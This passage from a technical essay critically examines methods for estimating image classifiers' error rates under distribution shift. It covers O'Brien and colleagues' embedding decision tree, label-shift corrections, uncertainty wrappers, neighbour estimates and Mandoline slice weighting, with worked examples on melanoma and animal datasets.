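In the animal results, by contrast, the optimistic estimates run from 0.2% to 2%, while the networks were wrong on 8% to 20% of the images. An estimate of no errors would have scored almost as well as the tree. For VGG on CODaN, for example, it would have scored 0.949, against 0.950 for the tree. The failure rates in the leaves, which are central to the method, contributed almost nothing here, and any warning came from the unknown share.

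### The melanoma cases

DenseNet on ISIC has the largest error in the table. The optimistic estimate missed 29 of the 41 percentage points, and more than a third of the images apparently fell outside every tested region. The cautious estimate of 48.9% is also less certain than the others, because the score alone is equally consistent with 32.1%.

Most of these errors must have been false alarms. O'Brien's thesis notes that 584 of ISIC's 33,126 images (1.8%) show melanomas. If the experiment used the whole collection, missed melanomas can account for at most 1.8 of the 41 points. The networks had trained on equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions, which would bias them toward predicting melanoma too often in a collection where it is rare.

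The study does not report the accuracy of the tree's separate estimate of missed melanomas. The F1 scores count only right and wrong answers, and the charts combine false negatives and false positives in a single bar. O'Brien and colleagues say the tree captured the overall mix of classes accurately in every task. That is encouraging, but an estimate can get the number of melanomas right and still be wrong about how many of them the network misses.

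Another experiment in the thesis suggests why networks trained on HAM10000 did so badly on ISIC. O'Brien trained a VGG network on HAM10000 and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.852 on HAM10000 and 0.599 on ISIC.

She then ranked six conditions by how much they revealed about the network's errors on HAM10000. Image saturation (colour intensity), which has no clinical relevance, came first, ahead of the patient's sex and age. Every melanoma in the training images had a saturation of 38% or less, while the benign lesions went up to 70%. The network could therefore do well in testing partly by treating strong colours as a sign of a benign lesion. Within HAM10000, its AUC was at least 0.93 on highly saturated images and at most 0.74 on the others.

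O'Brien took this as a sign that the network would not work well elsewhere, and she was right. This kind of warning is useful and requires no images from the new clinic. But it doesn't estimate the error rate, and someone has to think of measuring saturation.

### Was the tree best in 13 of 15 cases?

O'Brien and colleagues claim that the tree gave the best available estimates in 13 of the 15 cases. Their table of scores compares it only with their own older method, which produced no estimates for the six animal cases because they had no labelled conditions for the animal images. The 13 include those six cases. The tree scored better than the older method in seven of the other nine, including VGG on Cityscapes, where the scores were 0.985 and 0.984.

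The tree also gave two estimates in each comparison, one optimistic and one cautious, and the count uses whichever was closer to the observed error. The optimistic estimate alone would still have won seven of the nine comparisons, while the cautious one alone would have won three, tied one and lost five. However, the cautious estimate was the closer of the two in all six animal cases, and someone without labels would not know which one to use.

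The methods look closer when their results are averaged. Over the nine cases, the mean F1 score is 0.954 for the optimistic estimate, 0.949 for the older method and 0.945 for the cautious estimate. Their average errors are about 7, 8 and 8 percentage points, respectively. The averages are close mostly because of DenseNet on ISIC. Without that case, the optimistic estimate has an average error of about 5 points and the older method about 9.

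The tree matched the older method's accuracy without the class and condition frequencies that the older method needs. This is a good result, although a more modest one than 13 wins out of 15.

The comparison with the naive estimate matters more. O'Brien and colleagues say that the tree was consistently more accurate, but they show the naive estimates only as bars in a chart, without scores. They also say that the tree was consistently more accurate than the older method, even though the older method beat it twice. The size of the tree's improvement over the naive estimate is therefore uncertain.

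The version that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2023 also compares the tree with other recently proposed methods. According to its abstract, which gives no figures, the tree performed best on average. An average is a fairer test than a count of wins, but it can still hide a failure as large as the one on ISIC. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments, so the evidence for this method comes from the people who developed it.

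### Does the true error rate lie between the two estimates?

The optimistic and cautious estimates did not always enclose the true error rate, so a user can't rely on the cautious one as an upper limit. According to the study's text, the only exception was VGG on animals, but its own figures show another, AlexNet on CODaN. There the tree predicted failure for 2% of the images and an unknown outcome for another 15%. Counting every unknown image as an error gives a rate of 17%, but the true rate was 20%.

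Including both VGG cases, the tree failed in three of 15 cases. All three involved animals, and in each the tree underestimated the error, which is the dangerous direction. The judgment that the other 12 did not fail relies on the researchers' reading of their charts, because an F1 score alone doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low.

The ranges are also wide, with the two estimates about 15 percentage points apart on average. For AlexNet on JAAD, the range is 7% to 22%, so the network could be one that a developer might be happy to deploy or one that most would reject.

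The cautious estimate has a perfect score of 1.000 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but probably because two errors cancelled out. The estimate assumes that the network was wrong on all of the 13% of images with unknown outcomes, which is hard to believe because even random guesses are right half the time in a task with two classes. More likely, the network got many of those images right and made more mistakes inside the tested regions than the tree predicted. O'Brien and colleagues write that most of the failures came from images outside the tested regions. This may be true, but the agreement between the estimated and observed totals doesn't establish it.

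The same reasoning suggests a compromise in which half of the unknown images count as errors. Applied to the table, this rule is off by about 4 points on average, compared with 9 for the optimistic estimate and 6.5 for the cautious one. It is still off by more than 10 points for DenseNet on ISIC and AlexNet on CODaN. The comparison is also biased in the rule's favor, because it relies on the researchers' claim that the true error rate usually lies between the two estimates, and a midpoint does well when that is true. The rule would need testing on other data before anyone relied on it.

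### Flagging single errors

The tree flags every image in a leaf with a failure rate above 50%. O'Brien and colleagues compared this method with keeping every answer and with flagging the same number of images, taking those with the lowest confidence scores.

Keeping every answer gave the best F1 score in ten of the 15 cases. The tree was best in the other five, which were DenseNet on both pedestrian datasets and all three networks on ISIC. Flagging by confidence was never best, but it beat the tree in the ten cases where neither method helped.

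The researchers conclude that the tree helps when the network is doing badly. They pick out the cases with an observed error rate of at least 15% and say that the tree was best in three of five. Their table lists six such cases, and the tree was best in four:

| Case | Keep every answer | Flag by low confidence | Flag by tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, DenseNet | 0.863 | 0.809 | 0.902 |
| ISIC, VGG | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.905 |
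| ISIC, AlexNet | 0.879 | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| ISIC, DenseNet | 0.741 | 0.646 | 0.822 |
| CODaN, AlexNet | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.899 |

According to the thesis, flagging never helped when the error rate was below 15%. DenseNet on JAAD is a small exception, since its error rate was 12% and flagging raised its score from 0.935 to 0.939.

Someone without labels can't use a rule based on observed error rates to decide whether to flag images, but the optimistic estimate might work instead. It was between 9.6% and 16.7% in the five cases where flagging helped, and below 8% in the other ten. The pattern arises because images that land in the worst leaves raise the estimate and also get flagged. But a cut-off chosen after seeing these 15 results may not work on new cases, and several of the estimates depend on the researchers' description of their charts.

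F1 is also a strange way to judge flagging, because removing a group of answers raises the score only if more than half of them are wrong. A clinic might want a doctor to check a group of images on which the network is wrong 40% of the time, but flagging them would lower the score. The results therefore measure how well both methods choose answers to discard, and may underrate them as ways to choose images for review.

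For DenseNet on ISIC, the scores and the tree's estimate of the error rate together imply that the tree flagged between about 16% and 23% of the images, and that at least 86% of those were real mistakes. So the tree had found the right places in the embedding space, but the network's failure rate in those leaves was at least 25 percentage points higher on the new images than on the test set. This is one reason why the estimate for the whole batch was so low.

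In this case, low confidence was a poor indicator of error. The network misclassified between 19% and 36% of the images with the lowest confidence scores, less than the 41% expected from random selection. Even if the tree had been used to decide which answers to discard, more than a quarter of the remaining answers would still have been wrong.

### Safety functions

In her thesis, O'Brien treats flagging as a safety function. The term comes from functional safety, where it means an external mechanism that returns a system to a safe state, such as a relief valve in a chemical plant. For an image classifier, the safety function withholds the network's answer when the image falls in a bad leaf.

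All the robot's collisions had happened with distant goals, so O'Brien and her co-authors capped the goal that the network received at 37.97 inches, half an inch below the danger zone. A run still counted as a success only if the robot reached the original goal. In 100,000 new runs, collisions fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, and successes rose from 90.35% to 95.19%. Shortfalls rose slightly, from 4.18% to 4.81%.

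The researchers had not expected more successes. With the lower goal, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then moved as far forward as it could, which often took it beyond the original goal. The few remaining collisions happened when the goal and the obstacle's speed were both at the top of their ranges.

The new runs came from the same conditions as the original test, so the experiment shows how well the rule works without a distribution shift. The experiment also depended on knowing what the dangerous runs had in common, which allowed the researchers to change a goal of 40 inches to 37.97 inches and let the robot continue. There is no similar adjustment for a leaf defined by ten embedding dimensions, so the only option is to withhold the answer and have someone else look at the image.

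## What must be true for the estimate to be right?

Apart from sampling error, the tree's estimate is right if the network fails as often in each region as it did during testing and all the operating data fall inside tested regions. Subtracting the estimate from the true error rate shows where these conditions come from and how far off the estimate is when they don't hold.

### Where the error comes from

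Suppose somebody labelled all the operating data afterwards. For each leaf l, they could compare the failure rate in testing, e(l), with the failure rate in use, e′(l). Let p(l) be the share of operating data in the tested region of leaf l, u the unknown share, and e′(u) the failure rate of the unknown inputs. Then

true error rate = Σ p(l) e′(l) + u e′(u)

optimistic estimate = Σ p(l) e(l)

true error rate − estimate = Σ p(l) [e′(l) − e(l)] + u e′(u).

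The shares p(l) are the same in the first two lines because they come from counting the operating data. A shift that only moves inputs between tested regions therefore causes no error in the estimate, however large the shift is. The estimate is wrong only if a region's failure rate changes or the network fails on unknown inputs.

A modest change in the failure rate of a common, apparently safe region can affect the true error rate as much as a large change in a rare one. In the four-leaf example, leaf A had a failure rate of 1% and received 30% of the operating data. If its real failure rate in the new clinic is 15%, the true error rate rises by 0.30 × 14 = 4.2 points, but the estimate stays at 16.1%. Leaf D, with 15% of the data, would have to go from 60% to 88% to cause the same increase.

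The estimate is correct if each region's failure rate stays the same, but it can also be correct if the rates change and the changes cancel out. If leaf A's failure rate rose by 5 points and leaf D's fell by 10, each change would move the overall error rate by 1.5 points, in opposite directions. One accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that the regions' rates stayed the same.

A region's failure rate can change even under covariate shift, when the relation between images and correct answers stays the same. Suppose the network fails on 0.5% of the sharp images in leaf A and 5.5% of the blurred ones. If 90% of the leaf's test images were sharp, its failure rate on the test set was 1%. If half of the leaf's images at the new clinic are blurred, its failure rate there is 3%. Smaller regions that separated sharp images from blurred ones would fix this, but they would not help if the new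 clinic saw more of a rare melanoma that has the same embedding as a harmless mole.

Smaller regions also need more test inputs, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how closely a sample of n embeddings matches the distribution it came from. The distance between the two shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively occupy. Halving the distance takes about 8 times as many inputs if d is 3 and about 1,000 times as many if d is 10. A tree with a few dozen leaves avoids this requirement, but only by dividing the embedding space coarsely.

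The cautious estimate allows for the other source of error, u e′(u), by setting e′(u) to 100%. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the same worst case for a car's stop-sign detector. Their target is at most a 0.2% chance of missing a sign without a warning. They suppose that 0.05% of the inputs come from outside the intended conditions, German public roads, perhaps because the car has crossed into France. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside those conditions, so they assume the detector always fails there. That leaves about 0.15% for misses on German roads. To meet the target with 99.99% confidence, the detector can then miss at most about 105 signs in 100,000 test images, instead of the 148 it could miss if all inputs came from the intended conditions.

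The 0.05% is meant to come from fleet records and expert judgment, whereas O'Brien and colleagues get the unknown share by counting embeddings outside the boxes. Counting is easier, but an image's embedding can fall inside a box even when the image comes from conditions the network was not intended to handle.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a change

Suppose two clinics receive identical sets of 2,000 images, 600 of which fall in leaf A. The network is wrong on 6 of those 600 in one clinic and on 90 in the other, because more of the harmless-looking lesions there turn out to be melanomas. This puts the clinics' true error rates 4.2 points apart. But the embeddings, the network's answers and its confidence scores are the same in both, so any calculation based on them gives both clinics the same estimate. That estimate must be off by at least 2.1 points in at least one clinic. More images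 or a better tree would not help, but diagnoses for a few dozen lesions from leaf A probably would.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that we know the test distribution P(x, y) and the distribution of operating inputs exactly. With no restriction on the classifier, we can work out its accuracy if and only if this knowledge, together with our assumptions about the shift, allows only one P(y | x) for the operating data.

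If only one P(y | x) is possible, it determines the classifier's accuracy. To see why the accuracy cannot always be determined otherwise, suppose that two worlds remain possible, and that melanoma is more likely in world 1 than in world 2 for some images and less likely for others. A classifier that labels the first group "benign" and the second "melanoma" is more likely to be wrong in world 1 on every one of these images. Because these differences all have the same sign, they cannot cancel, so the classifier has two possible error rates and we cannot tell from the available data which is right.

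So no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every classifier under every shift. Garg and colleagues also conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. But in their proof they choose the classifier to suit the two worlds, whereas a hospital has one particular network. That network can make the same number of errors in two worlds even if different lesions are melanomas in each. So a given network's error rate may be easier to find than the correct answers.

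The theorem also does not rule out methods that assume something about the shift. Under covariate shift, Garg and colleagues show that we can weight each test input by how much more common it is in the operating data, provided the operating data contain no kind of input that was impossible in the test. They extend this to a summary of the input, which could be an embedding, if the summary keeps all the information needed to predict the label and its relation to the label stays the same. A leaf usually discards some of that information. The theorem does not address how often real shifts meet such conditions, which is an empirical question.

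In their music-streaming example, where reweighting helped under one shift and did harm under another, Leest and colleagues also tried optimal transport, a method that pairs each new input with a labelled test input and reuses its label. This makes sense if the recorded inputs have changed but the people behind them have not. Here are the average errors in the estimated F1 score:

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
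|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording, through a database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its own assumption held. When both changes happened together, the method that assumed no change did best of the three. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline, for example by recording whether a database join failed, which provides information that the inputs alone do not contain. A clinic could similarly keep a record of new cameras and changes in which patients its doctors refer.

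### When melanoma becomes more common

Label shift changes the failure rates within regions even though each class looks the same as before. Suppose a region holds 30% of all melanomas and 60% of all benign lesions. If a share π of the patients' lesions are melanomas, Bayes' rule gives the share of melanomas in the region:

0.3π / [0.3π + 0.6(1 − π)].

At 10% prevalence, the malignant share of the region's inputs is 0.03 / 0.57, or 5.3%. At 30%, it is 0.09 / 0.51, or 17.6%. If the network answers "benign" throughout the region, these are also its error rates there. A map fitted at 10% prevalence would still use 5.3% when prevalence rose to 30%. The region's share of all inputs would fall only from 57% to 51%, which looks like a minor change.

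A region that contains only one class does not have this problem, because it has no mix of classes to change. But errors tend to occur where the classes overlap.

The damage can be hard to see in the overall error rate. Take the melanoma network from the first section, which misses 40% of melanomas and raises false alarms on 8% of benign lesions. Use the simplest possible map, with one region for each of the network's two answers, and fit it to the original test set, where 10% of the lesions are melanomas. In a specialist clinic where 30% are melanomas, the map gives these results:

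| Share of all lesions | Map's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| False alarms | 12.9% | 5.6% |
| All errors | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Melanomas | 14.2% | 30.0% |

The overall estimate is off by only 1.2 points, but the estimate of missed melanomas is less than a third of the true figure. The estimated number of melanomas has moved in the right direction but is still less than half the true number. A finer map could separate the classes better and reduce these errors, but the estimates of missed melanomas and false alarms would still need to be checked separately.

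A correction for label shift works with classes instead of regions. The network's failure rate on each class stays the same, so we need only the new class frequencies. In this example, the network answers "melanoma" for 60% of melanomas and 8% of benign lesions. If it gives that answer for 23.6% of the clinic's images, then

0.60π + 0.08(1 − π) = 0.236,

which gives π = 0.30. Weighting the two failure rates by these frequencies gives the true error rate, 17.6%. This is the idea behind BBSE, one of two corrections that Garg and colleagues describe.

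The correction assumes that each class looks the same in the test set and the operating data. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) consider this reasonable when the label causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms (*Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). A change of camera would break the assumption even if the disease stayed the same. Every class in the operating data must also occur in the test set, because otherwise that class has no measured failure rate to reweight.

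The network must also respond differently to the classes. Here the gap between 60% and 8% is 52 points, so a one-point error in the share of "melanoma" answers becomes an error of about two points in the estimated prevalence. If the gap were only 10 points, the same error would become ten points.

The other correction, MLLS, finds the class frequencies that best explain the operating inputs. It uses the probability of each class given the input, so those probabilities must be accurate under the original conditions. The method also requires that no class's distribution be a combination of the others'. Lee and colleagues extend label-shift estimates to outcomes that are measurements instead of classes. They start with a guess at the ratio of new to old frequencies and improve it by repeating the same estimation procedure.

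None of these corrections shows that the shift was a label shift. In the specialist clinic, we used only the counts of the network's answers, which were 236 "melanoma" and 764 "benign" per 1,000 images. Those counts are consistent with two assumptions that give different error rates. If each answer is right as often as it was in the test, the error rate is 16.4%. If the images in each class look as they did in the test, as label shift assumes, it is 17.6%.

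Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve. They claim that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier, but one term in their calculation has the wrong sign. The two error rates are equal if the classes are equally common in the test data and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves. The general result still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose error rates differ under the two assumptions.

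### Sampling error

Even if no failure rate changes, the test set provides only a sample from each leaf. If leaf l has N(l) independent test inputs, the variance of the estimate from this source is

Σ p(l)² e(l) [1 − e(l)] / N(l).

In the four-leaf example, this gives a standard error of 1.4 points. If the 2,000 operating inputs are a sample from a longer stream, the standard error rises to about 1.5 points. The naive estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, but it is 8 points lower than the tree's estimate, so the tree's extra noise matters little if its estimate is right.

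Leaves C and D hold only 15% of the test inputs but cause 90% of the variance that comes from the test set. Leaf D's 60% failure rate has a standard error of 7 points because it comes from only 50 inputs. With 200 inputs in that leaf, the standard error of the whole estimate would drop from 1.4 to 1.1 points. Developers can limit the labelling work by running more images from the original source through the network and labelling only those that land in leaf D.

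The formula fails for small leaves with no errors. If a leaf has 20 test inputs and the network got all of them right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a network with a true failure rate of 10% would also get all 20 right 12% of the time. The formula also gives too small a standard error if the test set contains many images of the same patients, since those images are not independent.

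Bounds that allow for sampling error can be much higher than the measured rate. In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) simulated a classifier that got 3% of 200 test points from one class wrong. Their upper bound was 7.3%, even though they assumed the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, which should tighten the bound. In another run, increasing the number of test points from 150 to 300 lowered the bound from 12.3% to 7.9%.

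### Fitting and measuring on the same data

It is tempting to check a tree by putting the test set back through it and comparing the estimate with the test error rate. The two always match. Each leaf's weight is now its share of the test set, N(l) / N, so the estimate is

Σ [N(l) / N] × [errors in l / N(l)] = total errors / N.

The leaf sizes cancel out. In the four-leaf example, the contributions of 0.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points add up to the test error rate of 8%. A tree with random splits would also pass this check, so it may catch a programming mistake but can't show whether the tree has found real differences between regions.

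O'Brien and colleagues use the same test set to choose the splits and to measure the failure rates in the leaves. This exaggerates the differences between leaves, because the fitting procedure selects groups with unusually many or few errors, and some groups are unusual by chance.

Suppose the embedding contains no information about errors, and the network fails on 8% of inputs in every region of the embedding space. A group of 50 test inputs should contain about 4 errors, and the chance of 10 or more is about 0.6%. But if the procedure tests the 50 inputs with the highest values on each of 4,096 dimensions, and these groups behave like independent samples, it will find about 23 groups with at least 10 errors. The tree then records a failure rate of at least 20% for a leaf where the real rate is 8%.

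This matters when the operating data shift. If a leaf with 10 errors in 50 inputs receives 30% of the operating data instead of 5%, the estimated error rate rises from 8% to about 11%, while the true rate stays at 8%. Leaves that look safe by chance cause the opposite mistake because their recorded failure rates are too low.

Very small leaves cause another problem. A leaf with only one test input has a box of zero width, so nearly every operating input that reaches it counts as unknown, and an error in that leaf adds almost nothing to the optimistic estimate. This may partly explain why the optimistic estimates for animals were all 2% or less, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report leaf sizes.

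Developers can fix this by splitting the test set. They fit the tree on one half, then use the other to measure the failure rates and draw the boxes. Chance patterns from the first half would reappear in the second only by chance, so the search no longer biases the measured rates. Images of the same patient should stay in the same half.

Splitting would raise the standard error from the test set in the four-leaf example from 1.4 to about 2 points, because only 500 inputs would remain to measure the leaves. Developers can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves, fitting a second tree and averaging the two estimates.

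For the same reason, neither step can use the network's training images. Training adjusted the network's weights to fit those images, so their embeddings are not a fair sample of the embeddings that new images will produce. Yu and colleagues therefore compute their embedding statistics only on held-out inputs.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a related method that includes both the split and an allowance for sampling error. Their uncertainty wrapper is a program that runs alongside a network and estimates the probability that each answer is wrong. It treats the network as a black box, so it does not use the embeddings.

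*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a wrapper that uses a decision tree to estimate how often a network fails. The tree is trained to predict whether the network was right, and it sorts inputs by conditions that people can understand, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. Separate calibration data then give the failure rate in each leaf, and the wrapper reports an upper bound on that rate at a chosen confidence level. Another part of the wrapper estimates whether the input is outside the intended conditions, for example by checking the car's GPS position.

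A standard way to calculate such a bound is to find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the number of errors in the leaf. At 99% confidence, this is the rate at which so few errors would occur only 1% of the time. If the counts in the four-leaf example came from separate calibration data, the bounds would be:

| Leaf | Errors | Measured failure rate | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
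| A | 6 of 600 | 1% | 2.4% |
| B | 20 of 250 | 8% | 13% |
| C | 24 of 100 | 24% | 35% |
| D | 30 of 50 | 60% | 76% |

These bounds suit decisions about single answers. They are too cautious for a whole batch, because the error rates in all four leaves are unlikely to be at their upper bounds at once. Averaging the bounds with the operating weights gives about 22%, compared with an estimate of 16.1%. A 99% bound calculated directly from the average's standard error of 1.4 points is about 19%. Both bounds exclude the 10% of inputs with unknown outcomes.

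In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues applied the method to blood samples from 100 healthy donors. Four small networks classified each cell as a lymphocyte (a type of white blood cell) or as one of three lymphocyte subtypes. The researchers used samples from 33 donors to fit the trees, another 33 to calibrate the leaves, and the remaining 34 for testing. They set the confidence level at 99% and pruned leaves with fewer than 200 calibration cells for lymphocytes or 50 for the subtypes.

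They also tried fitting separate trees for the network's positive and negative answers, which users of an embedding map could also do. The separate trees sometimes worked better than a single tree that had the answer as an input.

The researchers scored the wrappers by the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, and separated the part caused by underestimating the network's errors. For the two simplest lymphocyte wrappers, that part was about 1% of the score or less. The bounds therefore worked on new donors, but these donors were also healthy, so the test is weak evidence about patients with a blood disease. The roughly 2.3 million calibration cells also came from only 33 people. Cells from one person are likely to resemble each other, so a bound that counts every cell as independent can be too tight for a new person.

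Jöckel and colleagues also used the wrappers to estimate how common a class is in a whole sample, with limits that allow for the network's mistakes. If a network calls 1,000 cells lymphocytes and each answer has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the lower limit on the number of lymphocytes is 980. If it also rejects 3,000 other cells and each rejection has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the upper limit is 1,030.

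All these bounds require the calibration data to represent the conditions of use. If leaf A's failure rate is 15% in the new clinic, a bound of 2.4% is wrong, and raising the confidence level to 99.99% would still leave the bound far below 15%.

The hard borders between leaves are another weakness. Gerber and colleagues note that a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres can get very different estimates. A slight change in the camera could push many inputs in a batch across a border together. If 5% of the inputs moved from leaf A to leaf D, the estimated error rate would rise by about 3 points, even if the images were no harder. Gerber and colleagues compared several softer alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests looked the most promising, but they were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree.

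## What other models of the embedding space yield an error rate?

The decision tree creates hard borders between leaves, which other methods can avoid. A method can give each operating input its own region, made up of the nearest test inputs, or weight each test input individually without forming regions. It can also predict the error rate from a property of the whole batch, such as its distance from the training data, without locating the failures. These methods differ widely in how much labelled data they need and in how they treat inputs unlike any in the test set.

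### Averaging the failures of nearby test inputs

The neighbour estimate starts from the same data as the tree: test embeddings marked right or wrong, and unlabelled operating embeddings. For each operating input, it finds the k nearest test embeddings and calculates the share that the network got wrong. The estimated error rate is the average of those shares over all M operating inputs:

error rate ≈ (1/M) Σ (errors among the k nearest test inputs) / k.

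Suppose k is 10 and there are three operating inputs, whose neighbours include 0, 1 and 5 errors. The shares are 0%, 10% and 50%, so the estimate is their average, 20%.

A coarser version groups the test embeddings into clusters, for example with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. The tree's weighted sum then estimates the error rate with clusters in place of leaves, but the clusters have hard borders, as the leaves did.

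The tree assumes that each leaf's failure rate stays the same. The neighbour estimate assumes that the network fails on an operating input about as often as on the test inputs around it, which is plausible only if distance is related to errors. Ordinary distance adds up the differences on all 4,096 dimensions, so a few dimensions that respond strongly to lighting can determine which images count as neighbours, even if lighting doesn't affect the network's mistakes. The tree rarely splits on such dimensions, because doing so doesn't separate errors from correct answers. But neighbours and k-means clusters don't depend on where the errors fell, so they avoid the tree's bias towards forming leaves around chance groups of errors.

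A shift can also make a few test inputs very influential. If a new camera moves all the operating embeddings in one direction, the same few test inputs may be the nearest neighbours of thousands of images. Every input also has nearest neighbours, even if they are far away. One remedy is a cut-off, such as the distance within which 99% of fresh test inputs have their tenth neighbour. Operating inputs whose tenth neighbour is farther away would count as unknown, and without a shift they would make up about 1% of the total.

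The closest published work uses neighbours for purposes other than estimating error. *Exploring Beyond Logits* (2024) labels an unlabelled image by a vote among the nearest labelled embeddings. The vote needs neighbours whose labels indicate the right answer, whereas an error estimate can tolerate a mixed neighbourhood if the mix is stable. The paper also notes that the nearest embeddings may be unlabelled. Anyone with a small test set and a large archive has this problem, and must skip the unlabelled embeddings and rely on similarity to more distant labelled ones.

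Different inputs can also end up with almost the same embedding, which is called feature collapse. This tends to happen near the end of a network, so Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, find an input's neighbours in several hidden layers. They fit a Gaussian process to each layer's neighbours. This kind of model makes less certain predictions further from its data. They then combine the layers' predictions, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

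Their method predicts numerical quantities and how uncertain each prediction is. It separates uncertainty due to noisy data from uncertainty due to a lack of similar data nearby. An error estimate likewise needs to distinguish a region where the network often fails from a region that nobody has tested. An image that is close to the test set in the last layer but far from it in an earlier one might belong in an untested region. Neither study estimates the error rate of a batch, so the two studies support parts of the neighbour method without showing how accurate it would be.

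### Training a classifier to find the weights

Reweighting doesn't require regions at all. Each test input can have its own weight, called the density ratio, which is how much more common inputs like it are in the operating data than in the test set. A second classifier can estimate this ratio:

1. Mix the test embeddings with the operating embeddings, and tag each one with the set it came from.
2. Train a classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the tag.
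3. For each test input, take the predicted probability q that it came from the operating data, and calculate the weight w = q / (1 − q) × (number of test inputs / number of operating inputs).
4. Average the network's errors on the test set with these weights.

In the four-leaf example, leaf D holds 50 test inputs and 300 operating inputs, so an ideal classifier would give q = 300/350 there. The odds are 6 to 1, and multiplying by 1,000/2,000 gives a weight of 3. The weights in leaves A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 2. The weighted number of errors is 6 × 0.5 + 20 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 30 × 3 = 161, and dividing by 1,000 gives 16.1%, the same as the tree's optimistic estimate.

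Researchers often rescale the weights to an average of 1, which makes the estimate less noisy. The weights in the example add up to only 900, because 10% of the operating inputs have no counterpart in the test set. Rescaling therefore divides 161 by 900, which gives 17.9%. This assumes that the inputs without a counterpart fail as often as the rest, and the result doesn't show how many of them there are.

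Like any reweighting under covariate shift, the method needs stable failure rates and a test set that covers the operating data. Leest and colleagues write that performance-estimation methods commonly assume the relation between inputs and answers does not change.

The second classifier can also separate the two sets using embedding dimensions that have nothing to do with the network's errors. If a new camera changes one such dimension, the classifier can distinguish the sets almost perfectly, and nearly every test input gets a weight close to zero. After rescaling, the estimate depends on the few test images that look slightly like the new camera's. High accuracy in the second classifier is therefore a sign that the weights are unreliable.

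*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel et al., 2021) demonstrates the problem using an irrelevant feature that was present in all the operating data but rare in the test data. As the feature was made rarer in the test data, the classifier-based estimate became less accurate than the uncorrected one.

### Weighting groups that people define

Mandoline leaves out irrelevant features by relying on what users know about the shift. Users write slicing functions, which are yes/no rules such as "the image is blurry" or "the text contains the word 'men'". Mandoline then weights the test inputs so that each slice is as common in the weighted test set as in the operating data. It fits a coefficient for each slice and for each pair of slices that the user marks as related. An input's weight is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its coefficients. Mandoline uses half of the labelled data to fit the weights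 and the other half to measure performance.

With a single slice, the weight of a test image is its group's share of the operating images divided by that group's share of the test images. In one experiment on photographs of faces, 1% of the test images and 30% of the operating images were blurry, so each blurry test image has a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30 and each sharp one a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7. The network got 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones right, so the estimated accuracy is 0.70 × 97.5% + 0.30 × 91%, or about 95.6%, which matches the observed accuracy.

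Slices are often unreliable. A keyword rule, for example, will miss some of the texts it is meant to find. Users can specify how often each slice is right, and the method uses this to correct the weights.

The table gives estimation errors in percentage points. In the first two rows, the researchers created the shift by changing the proportions of known slices. The last two rows cover eight language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For these models, the shift is from SNLI, which has a single genre of text, to the more varied MNLI.

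| Shift | No correction | Classifier weights | Slice weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blurry faces | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments about a different mix of groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, average | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| SNLI to MNLI, worst model | 15.6 | 17.9 | 5.9 |

The first two rows are easy cases, because the slices capture the whole shift by design. The move to MNLI is more realistic. Slice weights removed less than half of the average error there, but they prevented the largest mistakes, while classifier weights made the worst case worse. The slices for this task were defined by the model's predicted class and how uncertain its output was, rather than by topic or writing style.

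A harder test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words. With one slice for shared words, the estimated error rate was off by 16.9 points. With further slices it was off by 5.9 points, and with the second classifier's output as one more slice, by 0.6. Without labels, however, someone would have had five different estimates and no way to check which slices were enough.

Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimation error that explains this behaviour. One part of the bound comes from relevant changes that the slices miss, and more labelled data doesn't reduce it. Another part is sampling noise, which grows with the largest weight. Adding slices tends to reduce the first part and increase the second. Choosing the depth of a decision tree involves the same trade-off. An embedding map is a form of slice weighting in which an algorithm chooses the slices, so nobody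 has to guess what will change, but it is hard to tell which changes the tree's leaves miss.

### Predicting accuracy from distance

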